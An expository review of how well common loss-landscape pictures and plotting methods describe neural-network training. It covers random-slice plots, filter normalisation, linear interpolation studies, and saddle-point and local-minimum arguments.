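# Loss-landscape pictures and how well they match neural-network training

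## Common pictures of the loss surface and what each assumes

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, a long list of numbers, so that its outputs on a set of examples come as close as possible to the correct ones. The loss is a single number that measures how far off the outputs are. Every setting of the parameters has a loss, which can be pictured as a height above the space of all settings. These heights form the loss landscape, which is the graph of the training loss as a function of all the parameters.

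People who train networks talk about the loss surface as terrain. They worry about getting stuck in pits, describe valleys and basins, and choose training settings partly on the basis of these pictures. The comparison is close to literal because the loss does have a graph. But nobody can see that graph, since even a small network has thousands of parameters and a large language model has billions. Each picture is therefore a guess about the graph's shape, based on the two or three dimensions people can see.

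### A model with two parameters

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a network whose landscape fits on paper. Let the network have two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and let it multiply its input by both, so that an input x gives the output w₁w₂x. Suppose the training data holds one example, with input 1 and correct output 1. Taking half the squared error as the loss gives

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)².

*On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) uses a model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, whose loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. These minima form a hyperbola with one branch through (1, 1) and the other through (−1, −1), so there is no single best point.

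The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Here it is ((w₁w₂ − 1)w₂, (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁). Gradient descent steps against it, over and over:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient.

The multiplier η is the learning rate. At (2, 1), the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). With η = 0.1, one step moves to (1.9, 0.8), where the loss is about 0.135.

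The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope changes from place to place. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in which the curvatures act independently, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. At any minimum of the two-parameter model, one eigenvalue is 0, because moving along the hyperbola doesn't change the loss, and the other is w₁² + w₂². The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points. The origin is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero and the eigenvalues are +1 and −1, so the surface curves up in one direction and down in another.

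The quadratic approximation replaces the loss near a point by its value, slope and curvature there, and drops all higher-order terms. For a small displacement δ, with gradient g and Hessian H,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

On an exactly quadratic surface, gradient descent acts independently along each eigenvector direction. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks if ηλ is between 0 and 2 and grows if ηλ is above 2. With η = 0.1, the factor across the hyperbola is 0.8 near (1, 1), so gradient descent converges. Near (10, 0.1) the factor is about −9, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands about nine times as far away on the other side.

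These definitions stay the same when a network has thousands of parameters. *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, a widely used online lesson by 3Blue1Brown, uses a network with 13,002 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. The lesson draws the loss as a curve over one parameter, then as a surface over two. It then describes the gradient without a spatial picture, as a list of 13,002 nudges. The sign of each nudge gives the direction to move that parameter, and the relative sizes show which changes matter most.

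The computation needed for each step does change with scale. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over the whole training set at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random batch of examples instead, which takes much less computation but adds noise to the gradient, and smaller batches add more. Using batches also makes it less obvious which surface "landscape" refers to. Douglas Orr's essay *The Loss Landscape* notes that each batch defines its own surface, which is replaced at the next step. Orr generally prefers the usual meaning, the surface for the entire training set, which stays fixed while the gradient becomes uncertain.

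### The pictures people use

Orr's essay matches the terms of a physical landscape to those of training almost one for one. Latitude and longitude stand for the parameter values, altitude for the loss, slope for the gradient, the sharpness of the terrain for the Hessian, and a massive object descending under gravity for momentum. People who share this analogy still picture quite different terrain.

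The oldest worry is that gradient descent will get stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than everything immediately around it, though there may be lower points elsewhere. 3Blue1Brown's one-parameter curve has several valleys, and the random starting point determines which of them descent ends in. The essay *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023) explains that, on this picture, one would expect a large network to get stuck in one of exponentially many local minima long before reaching a decent solution. According to Welch Labs' *The Misconception that Almost Stopped AI* (2025), a video about how language models learn, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at first dismissed training by gradient descent for this reason. The video compares the algorithm to a lost hiker with no map who feels for the downhill direction. It then replaces the hike with an image in which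 a "wormhole" opens in the plotted surface and drops the parameters into a low valley. One viewer wrote, in *think about local minima in thousands of dimensions*, that they had pictured the model caught in a "false bottom" until the video changed that.

Forum discussions do the same. In one thread, someone asked how gradient descent could work when the loss of a realistic problem is not convex (not a single bowl). A reply quoted Ryan Moulton's essay, *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't*, which describes a minimum as a place with walls on every side and adds, "In 4 dimensions, you can walk through walls." Moulton argues that with the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3, there is almost certainly a way out. He still pictures the loss as terrain, but without pits.

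In the bowl picture, the quadratic approximation describes the whole surface, which has a single lowest point and rises in every direction from it. The bowl can be steeper in some directions than in others. Gabriel Goh's interactive article *Why Momentum Really Works* follows gradient descent on a bowl whose curvatures in three directions are 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, so even with the best possible rate, the error along the flattest direction shrinks by only about 2% per step.

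The picture of a ball rolling down the loss surface has two versions. In 3Blue1Brown's version, the ball simply follows the slope. In the popular story that Goh retells, plain gradient descent is a man walking down a hill, and the ball stands for momentum, a method that also uses earlier gradients. At each step it computes z = β × (old z) + gradient and moves the parameters by −ηz. When β is close to 1, earlier gradients affect the steps for longer, and the ball's inertia is supposed to smooth out zigzags and carry it over small humps.

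Another picture is a steep-sided valley with a river at the bottom. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, use it to explain an odd loss curve in language-model training, where the loss stays high while the learning rate is constant and drops sharply once the rate falls. Large steps bounce the parameters between the hillsides while carrying them downstream, and smaller steps at the end let them settle near the river. They define the river as a curve on which the gradient points along the eigenvector of the Hessian with the smallest eigenvalue. They assume that all the other curvatures nearby exceed that one by at least a fixed margin, and that the river's direction turns slowly.

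The picture of flat and sharp minima is usually paired with that of a shaken surface. A flat minimum is a low-loss point around which the loss rises little, by a stated measure, when someone perturbs the parameters, and a sharp minimum is one around which it rises a lot. Keskar and colleagues drew this contrast in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016) to try to explain why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data despite a similar training loss. They reasoned that the parameters must be specified more precisely at a sharp minimum than at a flat one, and that this sensitivity hurts the network's performance on new data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) summarises the hypothesis that shaking provides the mechanism, with noise from small batches pushing the parameters out of the regions that drain into sharp minima and towards flatter ones.

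In the last picture, several networks may or may not share a basin, which here means a low-loss region connected by straight lines. Wortsman and colleagues, in *Model soups* (2022), averaged the parameters of networks that had been fine-tuned separately from one pre-trained network. The average of two networks lies halfway along the straight line between them, so averaging can work only if the loss is low there. When the group fine-tuned with a larger learning rate, the error rose along that line. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) offers separate "loss basins" as an intuition for why averaging failed on networks trained from scratch, and instead uses distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of others. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes averaging as most helpful when the networks lie in a common low-error basin.

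Put as geometry, the assumptions are these:

| Picture | What it assumes | A decision it guides |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain with pits | The surface has many local minima far above the lowest ground, and descent from a random start runs into them. | Whether to rely on gradient descent, and how many random starts to try |
| Bowl | The quadratic approximation holds, with upward curvature, over the whole region that training crosses. | The largest safe learning rate, which is 2 divided by the sharpness |
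| Ball rolling downhill | The slope changes little within one step, so training traces a smooth downhill path. | Lowering the learning rate when the loss oscillates, or adding momentum |
| Steep-sided valley | The surface curves steeply in some directions and very little in at least one, and the gentle direction turns slowly. | Keeping the learning rate high for most of the run, then decaying it |
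| Shaken surface | Sharp minima are easier to leave than flat ones under the noise that batches produce. | Batch size |
| Wide and narrow minima | Minima with equal training loss differ in width, and the wide ones keep a low loss on new data. | Which of two equally low-loss solutions to prefer |
| Separate basins | High ground lies between networks trained from scratch, while networks fine-tuned from one parent can share low ground. | Whether to average models or keep them apart |

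Several of these pictures can be true at once. For example, a valley may have a quadratic cross-section, and a surface with separate basins may have flat and sharp regions within each basin.

### Three ways in which a picture can be right

Goh writes that the heavy-ball story "isn't wrong, but it fails to explain many important behaviors". Wen and colleagues call their river valley a "useful conceptual picture". In *The Best Things I Have Found on the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Neural Networks* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong recommends the Welch Labs videos and reports that the visual intuitions "click". Accuracy, usefulness and intuitive appeal are different merits, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

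A picture may describe the shape of the surface, which one can check by measuring losses and curvatures at actual parameter settings. A picture may also predict what happens during training, such as how the loss changes over time, where the parameters go, or what doubling the learning rate does. Checking these predictions requires training runs but not a map of the surface. Finally, a picture may lead to good choices, which one can test by seeing whether people who follow it end up with better networks, or equally good ones with less computation.

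An accurate description of a loss surface can still lead to a wrong prediction. The two-parameter model has minima of every sharpness from 2 upwards, but gradient descent with η = 0.1 cannot settle, from a typical nearby start, where the sharpness is above 20, so it would be wrong to infer that it might settle at any minimum. A picture can also predict well without describing the surface correctly. If the loss curve of a real run matches what a valley would produce, that is some reason to trust the valley picture for forecasting, but a surface of another shape might produce the same curve. Good training choices based on a picture are even weaker evidence about geometry. Someone who picks small batches because of the shaken-surface picture may get a better network even if small batches help for a different reason.

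### Why low-dimensional intuition is suspect

All the pictures come from two or three dimensions, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn that intuition formed there can often mislead in high dimensions. The most important fact here is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are typically almost at right angles. If we draw two random directions in d dimensions as arrows of length 1 and turn the axes so that one arrow lies along the first axis, the cosine of the angle between them is the other arrow's first coordinate. The squares of that arrow's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, which for large d is close to zero, the cosine of a right angle.

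*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the full distribution of the angle θ between two random directions. In p dimensions, its probability density is proportional to (sin θ)^(p−2). When p = 2, every angle is equally likely. As p grows, the angles concentrate around 90°, with a spread of about 1/√p radians. That is half a degree for the 13,002 parameters of the digit-reading network, and about a twentieth of a degree for a million parameters.

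The same holds for the angle between a random direction and any direction fixed in advance, including straight downhill. With two parameters, a small step in a random direction changes the loss by 64% as much, on average, as an equal step along the gradient. With 13,002 parameters, it changes the loss by only 0.7% as much. Welch Labs' *Loss Landscape Poster* shows the surfaces of six language models, each computed by stepping along two random directions. Such a plot can mislead partly because both directions are almost perpendicular to the next training step.

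## What a two-dimensional plot of the loss can and cannot show

To draw a loss surface, someone chooses a centre, usually the parameters of a trained network, and two directions to move in. Each direction is a list of numbers as long as the list of parameters. The height at the plotted coordinates (α, β) is

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη),

where θ* is the centre and δ and η are the directions. A computer shifts all the parameters at once, measures the loss, and repeats this at every point of a grid. Each measurement takes a pass over the training set, so a grid of 100 by 100 points takes 10,000 passes. Every height in the finished plot is the true loss of some network. But the plane holds a tiny fraction of the networks around the centre, and the choice of directions largely determines which features appear in it.

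### Filter normalisation

Distances in such a plot mean little without a scale that accounts for the size of the weights. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing those of the next layer by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But a step of length 1 has little effect where the weights are large and can ruin the network's performance where they are small, so the minimum for the same function can look wide or narrow. The equivalent minima of the two-parameter model at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) differ in this way.

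Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, measure each step relative to the weights it changes. They first draw a random direction, with one Gaussian number for each parameter. They then divide it into filters, which are the groups of weights that each produce one output of a layer (in an ordinary layer, the weights that feed one neuron). Finally, they rescale each group so that it has the same length as the matching group in the network:

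d_ij ← (d_ij / ‖d_ij‖) × ‖θ_ij‖,

where i numbers the layers and j the filters. They do the same for the second direction. After this, moving to α = 0.1 changes every filter by a tenth of its own length.

In the two-parameter model each weight is its own filter, so a normalised direction is (w₁, w₂), up to signs. Moving by α along it from any minimum gives the loss ½((1 + α)² − 1)², so the plots at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) become identical. In larger networks, normalisation cancels the rescaling of a whole layer, but not of a single neuron. Rescaling a neuron by enlarging the weights into it and shrinking the weights out of it changes only one weight in each filter of the next layer, while normalisation adjusts only the filter's total length.

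The scale of a network's weights can make a minimum look misleadingly wide or narrow. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with batches of 128 and again with batches of 8,192. On the line between the two results, the small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch one narrow. When they added weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the large-batch minimum looked wider, although the small-batch network did better on new images both times. In each case the minimum with the smaller weights looked narrower. With filter normalisation, the large-batch minimum looked only slightly narrower than the small-batch one.

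### The skip-connection plots

The best-known plots in the same work compare networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections. A skip connection adds the input of a group of layers to its output. At 20 layers the two versions looked similar, with smooth, bowl-like contours. Without skip connections, the 56-layer plot had large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the centre, and the 110-layer plot was even more rugged. With skip connections, the contour at a loss of 0.1 had almost the same width and shape at 110 layers as at 20. Giving the 56-layer networks up to eight times as many filters per layer also made their plots smoother.

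Li and colleagues suggest that this is why skip connections make deep networks trainable. Randomly initialised networks typically start with a loss below 2.5. In the smooth plots the bowl rises to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In the rugged plots the bowl ends at a lower loss, and training may start outside it, where the gradient is a poor guide. SGD failed to train a 156-layer network without skip connections, which fits this account. However, the plots are centred on trained networks, and a random starting point almost certainly lies outside the plotted plane, so the plots don't show how the loss changes between that point and the bowl.

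### Why a saddle can look like a bowl

A smooth plot makes it tempting to conclude that the whole surface is smooth and bowl-shaped. How far that follows depends on what a random slice measures. Take a direction of length 1 and let c₁, …, c_d be its coordinates along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are λ₁, …, λ_d. Then

curvature along the direction = λ₁c₁² + … + λ_d c_d².

The squared components of a unit direction along the Hessian's eigenvectors add up to 1, and for a random direction each is 1/d on average, where d is the number of parameters. The curvature along a random direction is therefore, on average, the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace of the Hessian) divided by d. A random slice gives an estimate of this mean curvature, which can be positive even when many of the curvatures are negative.

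*Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) concludes that random slices generally misrepresent saddle points. Suppose a saddle has 1,000 curvatures of +1 and 900 of −1. The curvature along a random direction then has a mean of 100/1,900, or about 0.053, and a standard deviation of about √(2/1,902), or 0.032. A direction curves downwards only if its curvature is more than about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, which is true of only about 5% of random directions. A surface plot is more likely to show a downward curve because it includes every direction in a plane, but only about 19% of random planes show a saddle. Nearly all the others look like bowls, even though the loss falls in 900 independent directions.

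Böttcher and Wheeler report that the saddle appeared in only 0.5% of 10,000 simulated planes, a far lower figure, but their formula for the surface makes 800 of the curvatures negative, not 900. Either way, the problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. With the same proportions in 19,000 dimensions, the mean stays at 0.053 while the spread falls to 0.010, and fewer than two random planes in a million show the saddle.

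If a plot curves downwards somewhere, so does the full surface, but a plot that looks convex shows only that the positive curvatures outweigh the negative ones there, and there may still be many negative ones. Li and colleagues warn of this, and to look for hidden downward curvature they computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian at each point of their plots. In the bowl-like regions, the most negative eigenvalue was small compared with the most positive. For DenseNet, another design with skip connections, it stayed below 1% of the most positive eigenvalue's size over a large region.

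The axes can also be eigenvectors of the Hessian. Böttcher and Wheeler use the two with the largest positive and the most negative curvature. For a 56-layer network with 855,770 parameters, the full Hessian would have more than 700 billion entries, but their algorithm uses only its product with a given vector, which takes two rounds of gradient computation. The largest eigenvalue was 5,007.9 and the most negative was −16.4. A plot along filter-normalised random directions showed a bowl with its lowest point almost at the centre, while the eigenvector plot showed a saddle.

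That downward curvature is only 0.3% as large as the upward one, so it agrees with Li and colleagues' measurements. A relatively small negative curvature can still matter. In a 121-layer DenseNet, where the most positive and most negative curvatures were 1,937.5 and −109.1, moving along the downward direction reduced the training loss to less than a tenth of its value at the centre. The loss on new images was large at the new point, so this descent would not have been useful in practice.

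Eigenvector plots exaggerate the curvature of the loss because they show only the two most extreme curvatures out of hundreds of thousands. They don't show how many of the others are negative.

### Plotting the path of training

Random directions are even worse at showing the path of training, because they are almost perpendicular to it. When Li and colleagues projected a training path onto two random directions, it looked like a tiny, aimless wiggle. When they used one axis from the start to the solution and a random second axis, the path looked straight, because the random axis captured almost none of the sideways movement.

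Li and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to choose the two directions for plotting a training path. They recorded the parameters after each pass over the training set and subtracted the final parameters from each record. The first principal component is the direction in which these points vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. In the plane of these two directions, the path at first ran downhill, perpendicular to the contours, and in some runs it later circled the solution. The two directions captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the path, which they took as evidence that training paths are extremely low-dimensional.

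A random walk, which has no landscape to follow, can give a similar result. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives the result of applying PCA to a walk in which every step goes in a fresh random direction. At step t of n, the walk's coordinate along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, and other pairs give looping patterns called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The variance along component k of a long random walk falls as 1/k², so the first two components hold about 76% of it. A high-dimensional random walk can therefore look like a smooth curve in a plane, and finding between 40% and 90% of a path's variance in two components doesn't tell us whether the landscape guided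 it.

Apparent turns in such a plot need the same caution. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies PCA to networks' outputs during training and treats the path's shape as meaningful only because the loss on unfamiliar kinds of data showed a matching trend.

A stricter test is to rebuild the trained network from a few components and see whether it still works. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) does this for small networks that begin to generalise only long after they fit their training data. Two to six components recovered more than 95% of the original accuracy in all 15 settings, for networks with up to 2.2 million parameters. Recovering 99% took more than 30 components in some settings. The directions of greatest variation could have failed to preserve what the network had learned, even though some low-dimensional space was bound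 to work, since the line from the initial network to the trained one contains the trained network.

### Why a slice changes shape during training

Animated plots often keep the same directions and redraw the surface around the current parameters as training proceeds. This makes the surface seem to move, as in the Welch Labs video where a "wormhole" opens beneath the parameters. With full-batch training, the landscape is fixed, but the plotted slice changes because training also moves the parameters in directions outside the slice.

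Suppose we plot the loss of the two-parameter model against w₁ alone. For a given w₂, the loss is ½(w₂w₁ − 1)², a parabola in w₁ with curvature w₂² and its minimum at w₁ = 1/w₂. If training starts at (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0.1), the plotted curve has curvature 0.01 and its minimum is at w₁ = 10. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 barely changes w₁ but raises w₂, and finishes near (2.05, 0.49). By then the curvature is about 24 times as large, and the minimum has moved from 10 to about 2.05, where w₁ now is. The plot shows the minimum moving toward a nearly constant w₁, but on the full surface the parameters moved downhill, mostly along w₂, which the plot leaves out.

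A two-dimensional slice can show a barrier of high loss near the current parameters even when a path of decreasing loss runs through dimensions the plot leaves out. When the plot leaves out thousands of parameters, there are many more such paths, and no two-dimensional plot can rule them out.

### The straight line from start to solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, took the simplest slice of all, the straight line from the random starting parameters to the trained ones:

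θ(α) = (1 − α) × start + α × solution.

They measured the loss along the line for seven kinds of model, including digit classifiers, a photograph classifier and a language model. The loss fell smoothly almost everywhere. It rose slightly near the start for the photograph classifier, and the line for one generative model crossed a poor local minimum that training had stayed well away from. They concluded that "these tasks are relatively easy to optimize". They also pointed out that the two-parameter model gives the same curve. Its loss from the origin to (1, 1) is ½(α² − 1)², which is flat at the saddle and then falls all the way to (1, 1).

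Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, found the smooth curve again for handwritten digits, but not in larger networks. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its starting value along most of the line. For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the loss was measured at 100 points and did not fall until the very end. When the line started from CIFAR-10 networks that had already trained for as few as 16 steps, the loss rose along it before falling.

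*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes the long plateau to the biases growing faster along the line than the part of the output that depends on the input, rather than to difficult terrain. Suppose a network has r layers, starts with very small weights, and has biases (constants added to the outputs) only in the last layer. At position α on the line, each layer's weights are about α times their final size, so the input-dependent part of the output is about α^r times its final size, while the biases are α times their final size. Halfway along the line in a ten-layer network, the input-dependent part is about a thousandth of its final size and the biases are half of theirs. The network therefore assigns every image to the class with the largest bias and does no better than guessing. Networks that Wang and colleagues trained without biases had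 a much shorter plateau in the error, or none.

The line can also rise in networks that train well. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) found rises mainly with large learning rates, with Adam (an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter), and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Among digit and clothing classifiers that were trained by SGD with batch normalisation and reached a low training loss, none showed a rise at learning rates up to 0.1, while 83% did at a rate of 1.

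As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's outputs trace a curve that ends at the solution's outputs. Lucas and colleagues also proved that if the loss is the squared distance to that end point and the curve turns through less than 90° in total, the loss falls all the way. This condition concerns how straight the curve is, not how an optimiser finds the solution.

Another experiment measured the loss along lines to a trained network from random starting points that weren't used in its training. The loss curves had the same shape as the curve from the real starting point, so that curve can't be a record of what one training run encountered. Following the line would also require knowing the solution beforehand, whereas gradient descent has only the local slope.

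Even if the loss falls smoothly along the straight line to a minimum, the plot doesn't show how hard that minimum is to reach by gradient descent. On any quadratic bowl with its minimum at zero loss, the loss along this line is (1 − α)² times its starting value, where α is the fraction of the distance covered. The curve has the same shape whether the bowl is round or a million times steeper in one direction than in another. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent would reach the minimum of the round bowl in one step, but it could need millions of steps in the stretched one.

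The shape of the loss along the line also does not predict how accurate the trained network will be. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 in many ways and compared the loss along each line with the network's accuracy on new images. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet gave a smooth descent and higher accuracy. Using less training data also gave a smooth descent, but lower accuracy. Among fixed learning rates, 0.1 and 0.001 gave smooth descents, while 0.01 did not but produced the most accurate network. When the line crossed a ridge, they restarted training from the top of it, and the new runs trained faster and ended up more accurate than runs from the usual random start.

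The real path can also differ from the line. In one digit classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues found a low but very steep obstacle between the path and the line, which confined SGD to a narrow canyon and kept it off the smooth line. If the loss falls all the way along the line, that shows only that a downhill route exists from that start to that solution.

### Topological summaries in more than two dimensions

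Some newer tools summarise how the low regions of the loss surface connect instead of drawing the surface. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss on a grid along two to five eigenvectors of the Hessian. The summary works like slowly flooding the terrain. As the water rises, a pool appears at each local minimum of the slice, and two pools join when the water reaches the lowest pass between them. A merge tree records which pools join and at what height. A persistence barcode draws a bar for each pool, and the bar's length is the height from the pool's bottom to the pass where it joins another, so deep, separate pools have long bars and minor dips have short ones.

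Chen and colleagues condense the tree into one number, the saddle-minimum average distance (SMAD). For each pool, they divide its depth by the full range of losses on the grid and multiply the result by the share of grid points that belong to the pool. For example, if the losses on the grid span 10, a pool with a depth of 2 and 30% of the points gives 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. SMAD is the average of these products, and a lower value means a smoother slice.

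In some networks that predict the outcome of chemical reactions, pools that were separate in a three-dimensional slice belonged to one connected valley in five dimensions. Any route through the three original directions remains available when two more are added, and the new directions may offer a way around a ridge. A ridge in five dimensions might likewise disappear in six. Adding more directions takes much more computation, because each one multiplies the number of grid points. On one graphics processor, a two-dimensional landscape took 73 seconds and a three-dimensional one took 927.

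SMAD can also be used to check the skip-connection plots numerically. For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report that adding skip connections reduced SMAD about 40-fold on average. That factor is very uncertain, because without skip connections the spread between random seeds (0.0098) was larger than the mean (0.0057).

The summaries can also show changes that curvature does not. In one pre-training run of the language model BERT, SMAD fell from 0.107 to 0.065 between steps 20,000 and 40,000, while the sharpness rose from 5.5 to 24 and the trace of the Hessian grew tenfold. The slice had become steeper but less broken up. These figures come from a single run, and the grid had only 11 by 11 points, so it could easily have missed small pools.

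## Do local minima and saddle points stop training?

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, neural networks were small and training them was unreliable. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, write that this reputation helped push researchers towards methods with convex losses, where every local minimum is as low as the surface goes. Theory also suggested that training would be hard, since finding the lowest point of an arbitrary non-convex function is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it in a reasonable time on all large problems. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, cites a 1992 proof that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, and adds that such worries "played a major role in shrinking the field". A doctoral thesis by Yunis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*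 (2026), still introduces non-convex losses with a drawing in which a ball may get stuck in a local minimum.

Choromanska and colleagues note that repeated training runs of larger networks gave very similar performance, although the loss surface had many local minima. If the random start had decided which minimum each run fell into, and the minima had very different depths, the results should have varied a lot.

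### The counting argument

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that local minima with high loss are so rare in high dimensions that saddle points are the real obstacle. Their argument concerns critical points, where the gradient is zero.

At a local minimum, no small step lowers the loss, so none of the d curvatures there can be negative. The argument assumes that the signs of the curvatures behave as if they were random. If each sign were a fair coin toss, all d would be positive with probability 2^(−d), which is one in four for two parameters and about 10^(−30) for 100.

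In a d × d symmetric matrix filled with random Gaussian numbers, the eigenvalues tend to keep apart, so they are not independent like coin tosses. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treat them as electric charges on a line, which repel each other while another force pulls them towards zero. Usually about half are positive and half are negative. If all are positive, they are crowded together, and because the number of repelling pairs grows as d², the probability of this falls as about exp(−0.275d²), where 0.275 is (ln 3)/4 rounded.

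In random landscapes, lower critical points typically have fewer negative curvatures. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, studied landscapes whose heights are Gaussian random numbers that vary smoothly from place to place. At a typical critical point of average height, half the curvatures are negative, and a histogram of all the curvatures forms a semicircle centred on zero. At lower critical points, the semicircle shifts towards positive values in proportion to the drop in height. Below a certain threshold, the whole semicircle is positive, and typical critical points are minima. Their formulas imply that about 20% of the curvatures are still negative halfway from the average height to this threshold, and about 2% nine-tenths of the way down. A critical point far above the threshold is therefore almost certainly a saddle.

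The shift also changes the odds. Moving all the eigenvalues up together is much less improbable than crowding them against zero, and in a random landscape minima make up about e^(−d) of all critical points. The three assumptions give very different fractions, though all are tiny:

| Assumption about the curvatures | Fraction of critical points that are minima | With 100 parameters | With 13,002 parameters |
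|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random signs | 2^(−d) | 10^(−30) | 10^(−3,914) |
| Eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix | about exp(−0.275d²) | 10^(−1,193) | about 10^(−20,000,000) |
| Critical points of a random landscape | about e^(−d) | 10^(−43) | 10^(−5,647) |

Minima can be a tiny fraction of critical points and still be numerous. The total number of critical points grows exponentially with d, and if the landscape covers a wide enough region, Bray and Dean's formulas imply that the number of minima does too. Gradient descent also moves downhill, so it doesn't sample critical points at random. The rarity of minima therefore cannot by itself explain why training succeeds. The explanation has to rely on the claim about height, that nearly all minima are about equally low.

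### Is a network's loss surface random?

Bray and Dean's landscapes have no data, layers or weights. Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive a random landscape from a network. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. If every unit on a path is switched on, the path contributes its input multiplied by all the weights along it. Otherwise it contributes nothing. To simplify this sum, they assume that:

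- the inputs on different paths are independent Gaussian numbers, although in a real network one input feeds many paths;
- every path is equally likely to be on, regardless of the input;
- the network has few distinct weights, spread so evenly that every possible product of them appears equally often;
- the squares of the weights have a fixed average.

The loss then takes the form

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) × Σ X_{i₁…i_H} w_{i₁} ⋯ w_{i_H},

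up to constants, where H is the number of layers of weights, Λ grows with the size of the network and the X's are independent Gaussian numbers. Physicists know this function as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose parts interact at random. Mathematicians had already worked out its critical points. For large Λ, those with only a few negative curvatures almost all lie in a band of low losses, between the global minimum and −2Λ√((H−1)/H). Critical points above the band almost certainly have many negative curvatures.

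The assumptions remove the correct outputs from the loss, as Kawaguchi points out, so it would be the same whatever the network was supposed to learn. They also remove the effect of the activation function. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the approach beyond ReLU, but they call the original assumptions "very strong". According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work no longer derives explicit links between networks and spin glasses, and instead uses spin-glass-like functions as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

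Choromanska and colleagues' experiments don't depend on the derivation. They trained 1,000 networks, with 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken images of handwritten digits. After they rescaled the losses to make the sizes comparable, the larger networks' results varied less. In the sizes they checked, up to 100 units, only about 1% of the curvatures were negative at the points where training ended. The correlation between training loss and loss on new images fell from 0.76 with 25 units to 0.41 with 500, so finding the lowest training loss mattered less in larger networks. This is direct evidence that poor end points become less of a problem as small networks grow. A spin glass behaves similarly, but this similarity doesn't show that the network's surface is random.

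Dauphin and colleagues looked for the predicted link between error and curvature. Because gradient descent moves away from saddles, they used Newton's method, which jumps to the point where the quadratic approximation has zero gradient, whether the surface curves up or down. For the digit images, they ran 200 searches, half from points near the paths of earlier training runs and half from random weights. Points with higher error had a larger share of negative curvatures, as in a random landscape. However, the distribution of curvatures was not a semicircle, and many of the curvatures were close to zero.

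Those near-zero curvatures cast doubt on the measurements. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that searches for critical points can stop where the gradient isn't zero. This can happen on the curve ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x. At x = √2, its slope is about 3.3 and its curvature is zero. The slope is steeper just to either side, so a search that minimizes the slope's size can stop there, although the only critical point is at x = −3. They call such a point gradient-flat because the surface there doesn't curve in the direction of the gradient.

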